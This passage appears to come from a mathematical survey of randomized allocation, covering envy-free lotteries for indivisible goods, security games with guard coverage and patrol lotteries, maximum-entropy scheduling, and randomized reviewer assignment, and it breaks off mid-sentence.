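The argument depends on exchanging a little of two types' lotteries, which is done by picking a person of each type at random and sometimes swapping their bundles. Swapping meets every capacity exactly only if a bundle uses the same resources whoever holds it. Group quotas and blood types violate this condition. For example, if only Ann may have the one available item, either Bob envies her or the item goes to waste. For such rules, the constrained pseudo-market has a weaker but more realistic guarantee, that people with identical constraints don't envy each other. Vakarova proved in 2026 that an envy-free lottery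 exists in much more general settings, with a weaker form of efficiency that rules out only changes that would benefit everyone.

Such a lottery can be hard to find even when it is known to exist. Cole and Tao show that even two people may have to exchange on the order of $2^{m/2}$ bits to find one when there are $m$ items. This holds even when an item adds less value the more a person already has, so complementarities are not the cause. *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries* (2023) gives a fast algorithm for any fixed number of people, and proves that finding the lottery with the greatest total value among the envy-free and efficient ones is NP-hard.

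### Telling the truth near a reference population

The existence theorem starts from people's true values, and a person might gain by reporting false ones. For large populations, Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova construct a mechanism that limits such gains. Before anyone reports, the designer describes a *reference economy*, meaning the share of each type in the population and the amount of each resource per person. She works out an envy-free and efficient target assignment for it, along with welfare weights that make the target optimal. Neither changes afterwards. Once the reports are in, the mechanism takes three steps:

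1. Find the exactly feasible assignments with the largest weighted sum of reported values.
2. Among all lotteries over these assignments, choose the one whose average is closest to the target.
3. Draw an assignment, and share out the bundles meant for each type at random among the people who reported that type.

Every assignment drawn is feasible, and the lottery is always efficient for the reported values. Envy and the gain from lying are both at most

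$$K\Big(e+\frac1N\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $e$ is the distance between the actual economy and the reference economy, and $K$ is a constant that does not depend on $N$.

Like the large-market results for earlier mechanisms, the proof starts from the idea that if one report cannot change the lotteries on offer, envy-freeness removes any gain from imitating another type. In a finite population, a small change in the type shares or resources shifts the optimal assignments by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and assigning whole people and whole items shifts them by at most a constant divided by $N$. The lotteries on offer therefore stay close to the target whether or not someone misreports.

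An example shows what happens as $e$ grows. Suppose the reference economy has equal numbers of engineers, artists and lawyers. Engineers value a seat in a design seminar at 10 and artists at 9, and neither group wants the law seminar. Lawyers value the law seminar at 10 and do not want the design seminar. With 1,200 students, 800 design seats and 400 law seats, everyone gets their favourite, and equal weights support this target. If there are instead 780 design seats and 420 law seats, the weighted sum is largest when the 20 students who miss out are all artists, so each engineer is certain of a design seat and each artist has a 95 per cent chance of one. An artist could gain a little by claiming to be an engineer. With only 400 design seats, no artist would get one, and an artist would gain much more from the lie. The assignment would still be efficient but no longer close to fair.

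The designer therefore has to know in advance every possible type and its values, how common each type is, and how many seats there will be per person. Strategy-proofness in the large does not require this knowledge, but it averages over random reports by everyone else. The bound above holds for the reports that other people actually make, truthful or not, as long as those reports together with the agent's true one are close to the reference economy.

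Alex Citanna and Mich Tvede reached related results independently in *Envy-free pseudo-markets for indivisible goods* (October 2026). According to Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova, Citanna and Tvede's model lets people start with possessions and bases fairness on the trades people make. Citanna and Tvede's incentive result relies on the best assignment usually being unique, whereas the mechanism above allows ties.

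Even if the designer knows the true shares, an actual population can differ from the reference by chance. If people are a random sample, $e$ is typically about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01 for 10,000 people. The $1/N$ term is then only 0.0001, so sampling error dominates the bound.

Rare types make matters worse because, as the proof stands, the bound applies only when $e$ is at most a quarter of the smallest type's share. With 1,000 equally common types, $e$ can be at most 0.00025, which typically requires a random sample of about 16 million people. Course allocation could involve far more than 1,000 types, since students can rank millions of schedules in any order.

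## Allocating guards when an attacker chooses the target

A security agency with more targets than guards has a similar allocation problem. It cannot split a guard between two airport terminals, but it can set the probability that each terminal has a guard and then draw the actual placement by lottery. A school district randomises to be fair to its applicants, whereas the agency randomises because an attacker could use a fixed schedule to choose which terminal to hit.

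### A lottery that the attacker can study

In a *security game*, a defender commits to a lottery over the permitted placements of guards. The attacker learns the probabilities, for example by watching the site for weeks, but must pick one target before he can know the day's placement. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu 2016) analyses a version in which the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded. If the attacker hits target $i$, the defender gets $r_i$ when it is guarded and $c_i$ when it is not, with $r_i>c_i$. The attacker gets $a_i$ when it is guarded and $b_i$ when it is not, with $b_i>a_i$.

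The usual solution is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, which consists of a lottery and a target. The target is optimal for the attacker given the lottery, and the lottery is optimal for the defender given that the attacker responds optimally to any lottery. "Strong" means that if several targets are equally good for the attacker, he picks the one that is best for the defender.

That assumption does little harm, though it sounds generous. Suppose there are three targets, and the attacker gains 6, 3 and 2 from hitting them unguarded, while the defender loses 2, 3 and 6 respectively. If the target is guarded, neither gains or loses anything. The defender has two guards. If she guards the targets with probabilities 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2, the attacker expects to gain 1 from each. The defender would prefer an attack on target 1, where she expects to lose 1/3, to an attack on target 3, where she expects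 to lose 3. She can break the tie herself by moving 0.2 percentage points of protection from target 1 and sharing it between the other two. The attacker then strictly prefers target 1, and her expected loss rises only from 0.333 to 0.337.

### Why coverage probabilities are enough

The *coverage probability* $x_i$ of a target is the total probability of the placements that put a guard there. If the attacker hits target $i$, the two players expect

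$$r_i x_i + c_i(1-x_i) \quad\text{and}\quad a_i x_i + b_i(1-x_i).$$

Because the attacker hits only one target, two lotteries with the same coverage probability at each target give both players the same payoffs. It doesn't matter whether a guard at target 1 usually comes with a guard at target 2. The defender can therefore choose the best probabilities first and leave the draw for later, as Hylland and Zeckhauser did with jobs.

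The calculation is simplest when the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Suppose the three targets are worth 6, 3 and 2 to both sides if the attacker hits them unguarded, and 0 if a guard is there. The defender wants to make the largest expected loss as small as possible. If she equalises the losses at some level $u$, the targets must be unguarded with probabilities $u/6$, $u/3$ and $u/2$. With two guards and three targets, exactly one target is unguarded in every draw, so these probabilities add up to one:

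$$\frac u6+\frac u3+\frac u2 = u = 1 .$$

The best coverage probabilities are 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2, which make the expected loss 1 whichever target the attacker picks. If the defender always guarded the two most valuable targets, the attacker would hit the third and she would lose 2. If she guarded each target two thirds of the time, he would pick the first and her expected loss would also be 2. With only one guard, her smallest possible expected loss would be 2, with coverage of 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

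To carry out the coverage, lay the three probabilities end to end on a line of length 2. Target 1 occupies the stretch from 0 to 5/6, target 2 the stretch from 5/6 to 3/2, and target 3 the rest. Then choose a random point between 0 and 1, and guard the target at that point and the target exactly 1 farther along:

| Random point | Targets with a guard | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 |
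| 1/2 to 5/6 | 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| 5/6 to 1 | 2 and 3 | 1/6 |

No stretch is longer than 1, so the two points always fall on different targets. The method works for any number of guards if every guard can go to every target and the coverage probabilities add up to the number of guards.

### If the attacker does not watch

The equilibrium above assumes that the attacker can observe the defender's habits. Xu points out that many attackers do little surveillance, and that some measures, such as plainclothes police, are hard to observe. In such cases, the natural solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each side's choice is a best reply to the other's.

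In the example where the defender fears an attack on target 3 most, coverage of 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2 is also part of a Nash equilibrium. The attacker is indifferent between the targets, and he hits them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With those probabilities, moving a guard would bring the defender no gain. Her expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac16\cdot 3 = 1,$$

three times as much as when he watches and she can steer him to target 1.

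Yin and co-authors proved in 2010 that if a guard who can protect a set of targets can also protect any subset of it, every optimal lottery for a defender who commits is also a Nash equilibrium lottery. An agency that does not know whether anyone is watching can therefore use the same lottery either way, although it cannot expect the same result.

### Guards as agents, targets as items

Guards are often not interchangeable. A police station may only cover its own area, and a dog team may be useful at some checkpoints and not at others. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, solve this case by treating the guards as agents and the targets as items. Let $x_{gi}$ be the probability that guard $g$ goes to target $i$, with no cell for pairs that are impossible. Each guard can be in only one place and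 each target needs at most one guard, so

$$\sum_i x_{gi}\le 1 \ \text{ for every guard } g, \qquad x_i=\sum_g x_{gi}\le 1 \ \text{ for every target } i .$$

These are the row and column limits of an ordinary assignment problem. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem also holds for rectangular tables with totals of at most one, so every such table can be implemented by a lottery.

To find the best table, Korzhyk and colleagues solve one linear programme for each target $k$. The programme maximises the defender's payoff if the attacker hits $k$, on the condition that $k$ is his best choice:

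$$a_i x_i + b_i(1-x_i)\;\le\; a_k x_k+b_k(1-x_k)\quad\text{for every target } i .$$

The defender then keeps the best of these solutions. With 10 interchangeable guards and 100 targets, the table has 1,000 cells, while a list of all the placements that use every guard would have more than 17 trillion entries.

For the targets worth 6, 3 and 2, suppose guard 1 can go anywhere but guard 2 cannot reach target 1. The defender can still achieve the same expected loss as without this restriction by sending guard 1 to target 1 with probability 5/6 and target 2 with probability 1/6, and guard 2 to targets 2 and 3 with probability 1/2 each. If guard 2 could reach only target 3, however, guard 1 would have to protect the other two alone, and the lowest possible expected loss would be 2, the same as with one guard.

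### Patrols that cover several targets

One guard can often protect several targets in a shift. An air marshal, for example, flies out on one flight and back on another. Call the set of targets that a guard protects in a shift a *patrol*. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find the defender's optimal lottery in each case:

| | One target per patrol | Two per patrol, always one from each of two groups | Two per patrol, any pairs | Three or more per patrol |
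|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable guards | Easy | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| Guards with different abilities | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A problem is "easy" if the computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Air marshals belong in the second column, because each patrol pairs an outgoing flight with an incoming one. Their problem is easy if every marshal can take every pair, but NP-hard if marshals differ in the pairs they can take, for example because they live in different cities.

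The method of treating guards as agents fails because two patrols can overlap. Suppose there are four targets. Guard 1 can cover targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Guard 2 can cover targets 1 and 3 or targets 2 and 4. If each guard chooses each patrol with probability one half, every target is on one of guard 1's patrols and one of guard 2's, so its probabilities add up to one. A defender who relied on this sum would conclude that all four targets always have a guard. But there are only four placements, and each leaves a target open:

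| | Guard 2 covers 1 and 3 | Guard 2 covers 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard 1 covers 1 and 2** | Target 4 is open | Target 3 is open |
| **Guard 1 covers 3 and 4** | Target 2 is open | Target 1 is open |

The guards always cover one target together and leave another unguarded. If an attack on any unguarded target causes a loss of 1, the linear programme gives a loss of 0, but the lowest achievable expected loss is 1/4, which the guards reach by each tossing a separate coin. Adding the guards' probabilities of covering a target gives the probability that it is guarded only if two guards never cover it at once, so each target needs a limit of one guard. The constraint on guard 1 and the limits on targets 1 and 3 then form an odd cycle, the same pattern that rules out a lottery in course allocation.

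The problem remains even when guards are interchangeable. Suppose there are three guards and two groups of three targets, and that a patrol can cover any two targets in the same group. Three guards can cover at most five of the six targets, because one group gets at most one guard. Yet a table that gives each of the six possible patrols a probability of one half appears to cover every target. Korzhyk and colleagues nevertheless found a fast method for this case, which works directly with placements instead of the table.

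When each patrol covers three targets, the game is NP-hard to solve. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this using an NP-hard puzzle, which asks whether some of the triples in a given list can cover every element of a set exactly once. They treat each element as a target and each triple as a patrol, and give the defender one guard for every three targets. She can protect every target all the time only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for solving the game would also solve the puzzle.

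Letchford and Conitzer (2013), in *Solving Security Games on Graphs via Marginal Probabilities*, found a similar divide for defenders who monitor the points of a network. The coverage approach finds an optimal lottery quickly for some combinations of network shape, patrol type and guard type. For the other combinations, it fails in some games and finding an optimal lottery is NP-hard.

### As hard as finding the best placement

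Xu proved a rule that covers these separate results and holds for every possible set of placements. It concerns the problem of finding the placement whose guarded targets have the largest total weight, when each target has a non-negative weight. A fast method exists for solving this problem with any such weights if and only if one exists for finding strong Stackelberg equilibria with any payoffs. The same is true for finding the Nash equilibria that are best and worst for the defender.

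With a fast method for finding the best placement, the defender can find the best lottery without considering every placement at once. She starts with a few placements and finds the best lottery over them. This also gives each target a weight, which measures how much extra protection there would help. She then finds the placement that protects the most total weight. If adding it would not improve the lottery, the lottery is already optimal. Otherwise she adds it and repeats. This procedure, *column generation*, is common in practice. Korzhyk and colleagues use a related method, with a guaranteed running time, for interchangeable guards whose patrols each cover two targets. Choosing the best pairs of targets for given weights is similar to the problem of matching people into pairs, which has a fast solution.

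The other direction is more surprising, since a game asks for only one optimal lottery, while the weights can be anything. Xu's proof shows that a method for solving games can also test coverage probabilities. Take a list of coverage probabilities $x_i$, all above zero. Build a game in which the defender earns $1/x_i$ if the attacker hits target $i$ and finds a guard there, and 0 if he finds none, while the attacker tries to keep her earnings low. A lottery with coverage $x$ would earn her exactly

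$$x_i\cdot\frac1{x_i}=1$$

on every target. Conversely, if she can guarantee herself at least 1, her coverage of each target must be at least $x_i$. Solving the game therefore reveals whether the defender can achieve the coverage $x$ or better. For the four targets and two overlapping guards, $x_i=1$ everywhere, so she earns 1 for each attack on a guarded target. Her best guarantee is 3/4, so the coverage is out of reach. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver had shown that a fast test of this kind can be turned into a fast method for maximising weighted totals, which completes the proof.

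The rule covers all payoffs for a given set of placements, but the problem can be much easier for particular payoffs. In Xu's example, the targets are the links between every pair of points in a network, and a guard at a point protects all the links that meet there. Finding the best points to guard is NP-hard when the links have arbitrary weights. But if all the links are equally valuable, the defender can choose the guarded points uniformly at random, because the links are interchangeable.

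### Lotteries in use

Xu lists several agencies that used such lotteries by 2016, and their problems fall in different places on this scale:

| Use | What a guard can cover | Finding the best placement |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport | Any one location | Pick the most valuable locations |
| Coast Guard boats protecting the Staten Island ferries | A path through places and times, limited by the boat's speed | A flow problem with a fast solution |
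| US Federal Air Marshal Service | Several connecting flights | A covering problem, NP-hard in general |

A computer could list every possible placement for Los Angeles, but the air marshals had far too many to list, so researchers used coverage probabilities. The ferry patrols were easier to calculate than one might expect with moving targets. The designers divide the area into places and the day into short periods, and connect a place in one period to a place in a later one if a boat can get there in time. Each boat follows a path through this grid, and several boats form a flow, like the water in the earlier algorithm for drawing assignments.

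Other lotteries scheduled ticket inspections on metro systems without barriers, where the inspector gains whatever a fined passenger pays. A non-governmental organisation in Malaysia tested similar methods for anti-poaching patrols. Agencies' adoption of the schedules is good evidence that the schedules were workable, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks, because attacks on airports and ferries were already rare.

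### Attackers who choose a route

A smuggler chooses a route through a network rather than a single target, and an inspector catches him if she checks at least one link along it. Coverage probabilities alone no longer determine the payoffs, because catching him twice is no better than catching him once. The inspector needs a lottery that avoids, where possible, checking two links on the same route.

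Suppose a smuggler travels from a port to a town and then to the border, with two roads to choose from on each leg. The trip is worth 10 to him, each road costs him 1, and he pays a fine of 10 if he is caught. Every route is therefore worth 8 before any fine, so to deter him an inspector has to catch him with probability at least 0.8 on every route. Suppose she checks each road with probability 0.4. If she decides separately for each road, she catches him with probability $1-0.6^2=0.64$, and he expects a profit of 1.6. With the same expected number of checks, she could instead check both roads on the first leg 40 per cent of the time, both on the second leg another 40 per cent, and none the rest of the time. She would then catch him with probability 0.8 whichever route he takes.

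In general, let $\rho_e$ be the probability of a check on link $e$ and $\pi_P$ the required probability of catching someone on route $P$. The chance of at least one check on the route can never exceed the expected number of checks, so every workable lottery satisfies

$$\sum_{e\in P}\rho_e\;\ge\;\pi_P \quad\text{for every route } P .$$

If this condition is also sufficient, the inspector can choose the cheapest probabilities that satisfy it and then look for the lottery.

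Dahan, Amin and Jaillet introduced this problem in a game between an inspector and a shipper who sends goods along many routes at once. They showed that the condition is sufficient in networks without cycles when the requirement has the form

$$\pi_P = 1-\sum_{e\in P}\mu_e ,$$

where each $\mu_e\ge0$ is a fixed reduction for using link $e$. In the smuggling example, the cost of 1 per road gives $\mu_e=0.1$, because the fine is 10. They used the result to compute a Nash equilibrium quickly. Matuschke (2022), in *Decomposition of Probability Marginals for Security Games in Max-Flow/Min-Cut Systems*, extended it to networks with cycles and found a simple way to make the draw.

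First, treat $\rho_e+\mu_e$ as the length of link $e$, and find the shortest distance $\alpha_e$ from the start to the beginning of each link, lowering it to $1-\rho_e$ if it is larger. Then choose a random number τ between 0 and 1, and check every link for which

$$\alpha_e\le\tau<\alpha_e+\rho_e .$$

Consider a network with a port, towns U and V, and a border, in which all the $\mu_e$ are zero and the inspector wants to catch every smuggler:

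| Link | Probability of a check | Distance from the port | Check when τ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port to U | 1/3 | 0 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Port to V | 2/3 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| U to V | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| U to border | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| V to border | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 |

The smuggler can travel through U, through V, or through U and then V. For each route, the ranges in the last column together cover every value of τ from 0 to 1, so the inspector always checks at least one of its links.

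The method works because the distance to the next link on a route is at most the distance to the current link plus the current link's length, $\rho_e+\mu_e$. A route can therefore miss only values of τ that fall in gaps of at most $\mu_e$ after each link, and these gaps total at most $\sum\mu_e$. The chance of a check is thus at least $1-\sum\mu_e$, as required. The method needs only one run of a standard shortest-path algorithm, even though a network may have an enormous number of routes.

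### The exact condition

The attacker's options need not be routes. They can be any collection of sets of elements, such as combinations of depots he could rob. Matuschke proved exactly when the simple condition on sums is sufficient for all requirements of the form above. Consider the lists of non-negative numbers $y_e$ that add up to at least one on every option:

$$\sum_{e\in P}y_e\ge1 \quad\text{for every option } P .$$

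The condition is sufficient if and only if every corner of this region has whole-number coordinates. Matuschke calls this the *weak max-flow/min-cut property* because, for routes, it leads to the classic theorem that the largest flow through a network equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck.

When the inspector must catch everyone, the reason is the same as for bihierarchies. Each whole-number corner is a set of checks that includes at least one on every option open to the attacker. If all the corners are whole-number, the check probabilities are an average of such sets, possibly with some harmless extra checks. If a corner is fractional, no lottery can produce it.

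For example, suppose a thief needs to visit any two of three depots, and guards watch each depot with probability one half. The probabilities for any two depots add up to one, but the guards would have to watch two depots every day to be sure of catching the thief, and they watch only 1.5 on average. The best they can do is to watch one random depot on half of the days and two random depots on the other half, which catches him with probability 5/6.

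For arbitrary options, Matuschke shows that deciding whether a suitable lottery exists is NP-complete, even if every option has only three elements and the inspector must always catch the attacker. If the sums are large enough, checking each element independently at random still achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63 per cent, of every required probability.

Some attackers gain more from combining links than from using each one separately. *Decomposing Probability Marginals Beyond Affine Requirements* (Matuschke, 2023) gives the example of a smuggler who sets up a network on roads without loops and earns money for every pair of towns he connects. Suppose towns A, B and C lie along a road, a connection between neighbours earns 2, a connection from A to C earns 4, and the fine is 10. Using one stretch of road earns 2, so each stretch must be checked with probability 0.2. Using both earns 8, so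 at least one of them must be checked with probability 0.8. The inspector meets all three requirements if she checks each stretch with probability 0.4 and never checks both on the same day.

The simple condition is enough here because an extra link is worth at least as much when the smuggler already has more of the others. The same paper proves a similar result for a saboteur who cuts power lines to disconnect towns from a generator. In both cases the lottery is fast to compute. The algorithm builds it one set of checks at a time, giving each set as much probability as possible without making the remaining requirements impossible to meet.

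The 2023 paper also identifies the collections of options for which any check probabilities work as well as they possibly could. In these collections, one lottery catches the attacker with probability

$$\min\Big\{\sum_{e\in P}\rho_e,\,1\Big\}$$

on every option $P$ at once. They are exactly the collections without odd cycles, which mathematicians call *balanced hypergraphs*. In the earlier assignment problems, the absence of odd cycles was necessary but not sufficient, because a quota could require a set to contain exactly two units. An inspector needs only at least one check in each set, which is easier to achieve.

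Smugglers on a single motorway, for example, can join and leave it anywhere, so each of their options is a run of neighbouring sections. The inspector can lay the sections' check probabilities end to end, as in the example with three targets, then choose a random point between 0 and 1 and check the sections containing that point and every point a whole number beyond it. A run whose probabilities add up to 0.7 then contains a check 70 per cent of the time, and a run whose probabilities add up to one or more always contains at least one.

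All these results assume that the inspector can choose any set of links on any day, which suits cameras and checkpoints better than a patrol car that needs time to drive between links. According to Matuschke, the game of Dahan, Amin and Jaillet becomes NP-hard when the inspector has a daily budget, even if the budget is only a limit on the number of checks.

### Screening airport passengers

The Transportation Security Administration divides its screening machines among around 800 million passengers a year in the United States, most of whom are harmless. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, worked with the agency on a system that adjusts screening to each passenger's risk level and flight. Their model sorts passengers into categories, and the attacker chooses a category to pose as, a time to arrive and a method of attack. Each passenger goes through a *team*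 of one or more machines, and some teams are better than others at detecting particular weapons.

Their table has a row for each category and a column for each team. If a category has $N_c$ passengers in some period and the table sends an average of $n_{ct}$ of them to team $t$, an attacker who hides among them faces that team with probability $n_{ct}/N_c$. The chance of detecting weapon $m$ is therefore

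$$\sum_t E_{tm}\,\frac{n_{ct}}{N_c},$$

where $E_{tm}$ is the chance that team $t$ detects it. As with guards, only the averages affect the payoffs, so the screener can optimise the table and then look for a lottery.

Each category's passengers form a row, and each machine's capacity covers the columns of all the teams that use it. These blocks overlap when machines work in different combinations. Suppose the teams are a metal detector alone, both machines, and an X-ray alone. Both machines' capacities cover the middle column, but neither block contains the other, and the constraints do not form a bihierarchy. Brown and colleagues prove that a bihierarchy is necessary as well as sufficient here too, and that only the most trivial screening problems have one from the start.

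The screener can therefore change the constraints until they form a bihierarchy. Suppose three passengers arrive in each of three categories, and each machine can handle six people. The screener can split the X-ray's six places into three for passengers who also use the metal detector and three for those who do not. Each new limit covers a single column, so the limit on passengers who use both machines lies inside the metal detector's limit, and the limit on those who use only the X-ray lies outside it. Every table that satisfies the new constraints can then be carried out by a lottery in which no draw overloads a machine.

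However, a split can exclude tables that a lottery could produce. Suppose an average of 3 passengers use only the metal detector, 2.5 use both machines, and 3.5 use only the X-ray. A split would have to reserve three X-ray places for the second group and four for the third, one more in total than the X-ray has. Yet a lottery can produce this table by sending three passengers through both machines and three through only the X-ray half the time, and two through both and four through only the X-ray the other half. The algorithm of Brown and colleagues finds the best possible lottery only under certain conditions. In their experiments, it was faster than column generation and found better strategies.

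These results assume that the attacker's gain is the screener's loss. The screener can then solve each period of the day separately and combine the answers. With other payoffs, this can give a worse strategy than solving them together. In *Get Me to My GATE On Time*, Schlenker, Brown and colleagues prove that when payoffs are general and the screener is unsure what type of attacker she faces, the problem is NP-hard even if she optimises only the table of averages. Their algorithm organises the attacker types in a tree and uses *branch and bound*, a search that discards any group of strategies that provably cannot beat the best one found so far.

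## What an attacker can infer from the lottery

Coverage probabilities determine the expected payoffs of a security game only if the attacker picks his target before learning anything about the day's placement. An attacker who passes one checkpoint on his way to another sees whether it has a guard, and may then be able to work out where the other guards are.

Suppose two guards protect four targets, and each target has a guard half the time. One lottery tosses a coin between the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Another makes all six pairs equally likely. The attacker looks at target 1 before he strikes:

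| Target 1 | Coin toss between two pairs | All six pairs equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Has a guard | Target 2 has one too, and 3 and 4 are open | Targets 2, 3 and 4 each have a guard with probability 1/3 |
| Has no guard | Target 2 is open too, and 3 and 4 have guards | Targets 2, 3 and 4 each have a guard with probability 2/3 |

If he can attack only targets 2, 3 and 4, he always succeeds against the coin toss. Against the six pairs he succeeds half the time, the same as if he had not looked. If he can also attack target 1 when he finds it open, his success rate against the six pairs rises to 5/6.

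Under any lottery with these probabilities, an attacker who watches target 1 learns something about the other three targets. They have one guard among them if target 1 is guarded and two if it is not. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that if the defender uses all her guards, watching any target that is only sometimes guarded reveals something about the others.

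### When the best coverage changes

The defender may do better by changing the coverage itself. In an example from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, there are again two guards and four targets. An attack on target 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 if a guard is there and −2 if not. An attack on target 3 or 4 gives her 2 or −1. The attacker's payoffs are the opposite. If he sees nothing, her best coverage is 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which gives her 0 on every target. If he can see target 1, her payoff depends on the lottery:

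| {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {1, 4} | {2, 3} | {2, 4} | {3, 4} | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −4/3 |
| 10/27 | 4/27 | 4/27 | 4/27 | 4/27 | 1/27 | −8/9 |
| 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |

The lotteries in the top two rows have the same coverage. The best possible lottery, in the bottom row, always guards target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking. But if nobody is watching, it gives the defender −1/3 when she could have had 0.

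Finding the best lottery against an attacker who can watch targets is NP-hard, even when every guard can go anywhere. The defender needs the probability that targets $i$ and $j$ both have guards, for every pair. Column generation must therefore find the placement with the largest total weight over pairs of guarded targets, which is as hard as finding the $k$ people in a network who have the most friendships among themselves. The problem becomes easy again if the attacker can watch only a few particular targets, because a computer can try every way of guarding those few and then fill in the rest.

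A defender also seldom knows which target the attacker is watching. If she guards against the wrong leak, she weakens her protection elsewhere, and an attacker could spread false rumours to cause this mistake. In 2018, Xu and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the coverage that would be best if nothing leaked and changing only the lottery that carries it out.

### Why the usual lotteries are easy to read

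Most algorithms for security games return lotteries over few placements because short lists are faster to compute. Xu notes that with $n$ targets, $n+1$ placements are enough for any achievable coverage, and column generation stops once its list can produce the best coverage. The method of laying coverage probabilities end to end on a line has the same weakness, since one random point determines every guard's position. If the four half-covered targets lie on the line in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the method produces the coin toss between {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

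Moving patrols make this worse, because where a ranger is in the morning limits where she can be later. In the 2018 paper's example, with two rangers, four areas and three periods of the day, a lottery over three patrol plans achieves the desired coverage, but a poacher who checks one particular area in the morning can always identify an area that will be empty in the afternoon.

### The most random lottery

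The *entropy* of a lottery that chooses placement $S$ with probability $p_S$ is

$$-\sum_S p_S\log p_S .$$

Entropy is large when the probability is spread evenly over many placements. With logarithms to base 2, the coin toss has an entropy of 1 and the lottery over six pairs has about 2.6. The *maximum-entropy lottery* is the one with the largest entropy among those with the required coverage.

It has a simple form. Each target $i$ gets a weight $\alpha_i$, and the probability of a placement is proportional to the product of the weights of the targets it guards:

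$$p_S=\frac{\prod_{i\in S}\alpha_i}{C(\alpha)},\qquad C(\alpha)=\sum_{S}\prod_{i\in S}\alpha_i .$$

Weights of 1 for targets 1 and 2 and about 0.37 for targets 3 and 4 give coverage of 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The pair {1, 2} then has probability 0.385, each mixed pair has 0.141, and {3, 4} has 0.052. If the attacker watches target 1, the defender's payoff is −0.91. That is close to −0.89, the best possible with this coverage, although the weights do not depend on which target he watches.

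The list of placements is usually too long to write down, so the computer draws one guard at a time. For this it needs only $C(\alpha)$, a weighted count of the placements. With interchangeable guards who can go anywhere, let $C_j(i)$ be the weighted count of ways to guard $j$ of the first $i$ targets. Either target $i$ has no guard or it has one, so

$$C_j(i)=C_j(i-1)+\alpha_i\,C_{j-1}(i-1).$$

With $k$ guards, the last target gets one with probability $\alpha_n C_{k-1}(n-1)/C_k(n)$. The computer draws that outcome, then does the same for the previous target with the remaining guards. Singh and Vishnoi (2013), in *Entropy, Optimization and Counting*, showed that, in general, a fast way to count the placements approximately yields a fast way to compute an approximate maximum-entropy lottery, and vice versa.

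### When counting is hard

Counting placements can be much harder than finding a good one. For patrols that move through places and times, sampling the maximum-entropy lottery is #P-hard even with two periods. It is at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that count the solutions to NP problems, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP.

Counting is easy in two practical cases. With a small, fixed number of patrollers, such as the one or two teams at a typical wildlife post, the computer can count period by period, recording only where the teams are now. The other case is air marshals who fly out and back, where different pairings can cover the same flights. If two marshals fly out on flights 1 and 2 and return on flights 3 and 4, either could take either return flight, so a simple count of pairings would include this placement twice. To avoid this, the computer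 can sort outgoing flights by arrival time and return flights by departure time, and count only pairings in which the marshal who lands earlier also leaves earlier. Every set of flights that marshals can cover has exactly one such pairing.

For other problems, Xu and co-authors offer a heuristic called CARD. It lists a lottery as Demeulemeester and colleagues do, but chooses each placement by drawing random weights for the targets and taking the best placement under those weights. Each run gives a different list, so the day's placement comes from a very large pool.

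### Simulated attacks

The experiments used randomly generated games in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. In small games with 20 targets and six guards, the exact solution for a particular leak beat the maximum-entropy lottery only when the defender knew exactly which target was leaking. It did worse when her beliefs were inaccurate or the attacker had misled her. The exact solution could handle no more than about 25 to 30 targets, while both entropy methods solved games with 300 targets in under two minutes.

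In games with two patrollers and nine areas, the attacker watched some areas in the first period and attacked in the last. As the number of periods grew, his gain against the maximum-entropy lottery approached what he would get without watching. He gained little even when he watched six of the nine areas, whereas his gain against the column-generation lottery kept rising as he watched more areas.

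For air marshals with 100 flights, 100,000 draws from the maximum-entropy lottery produced 99,997 different placements on average, compared with 2,199 for CARD and 53 for column generation. In 2018 the maximum-entropy method was being tested for the software that schedules US air marshals. The simulations provide little evidence about games in which the two sides' interests are not directly opposed, where a leak can sometimes help the defender by scaring the attacker off.

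### Reviewers who want a particular paper

In some assignment problems, the attacker is one of the agents. Large computer science conferences assign papers to reviewers with software that gives each reviewer-paper pair a similarity score, based on the reviewer's past work and her *bids* for the papers she would like to review. The software then finds the assignment with the highest total score. A reviewer may bid dishonestly so that she can praise a friend's paper or get a rival's rejected.

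Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, simulated reviewers bidding to get a particular paper, using data from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. The eighth most suitable reviewer for a paper, judged by past work alone, never got it without bidding, but always got it by bidding for it and against all others. With the same bidding strategy, the hundredth most suitable reviewer got the paper more than a quarter of the time.

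Their remedy is to cap the probability of every match. Let $S_{rp}$ be the similarity of reviewer $r$ and paper $p$, and let $x_{rp}$ be the probability that she reviews it. Each paper needs $\ell$ reviewers and each reviewer takes at most $u$ papers. The organisers choose caps $Q_{rp}$ and solve a linear programme:

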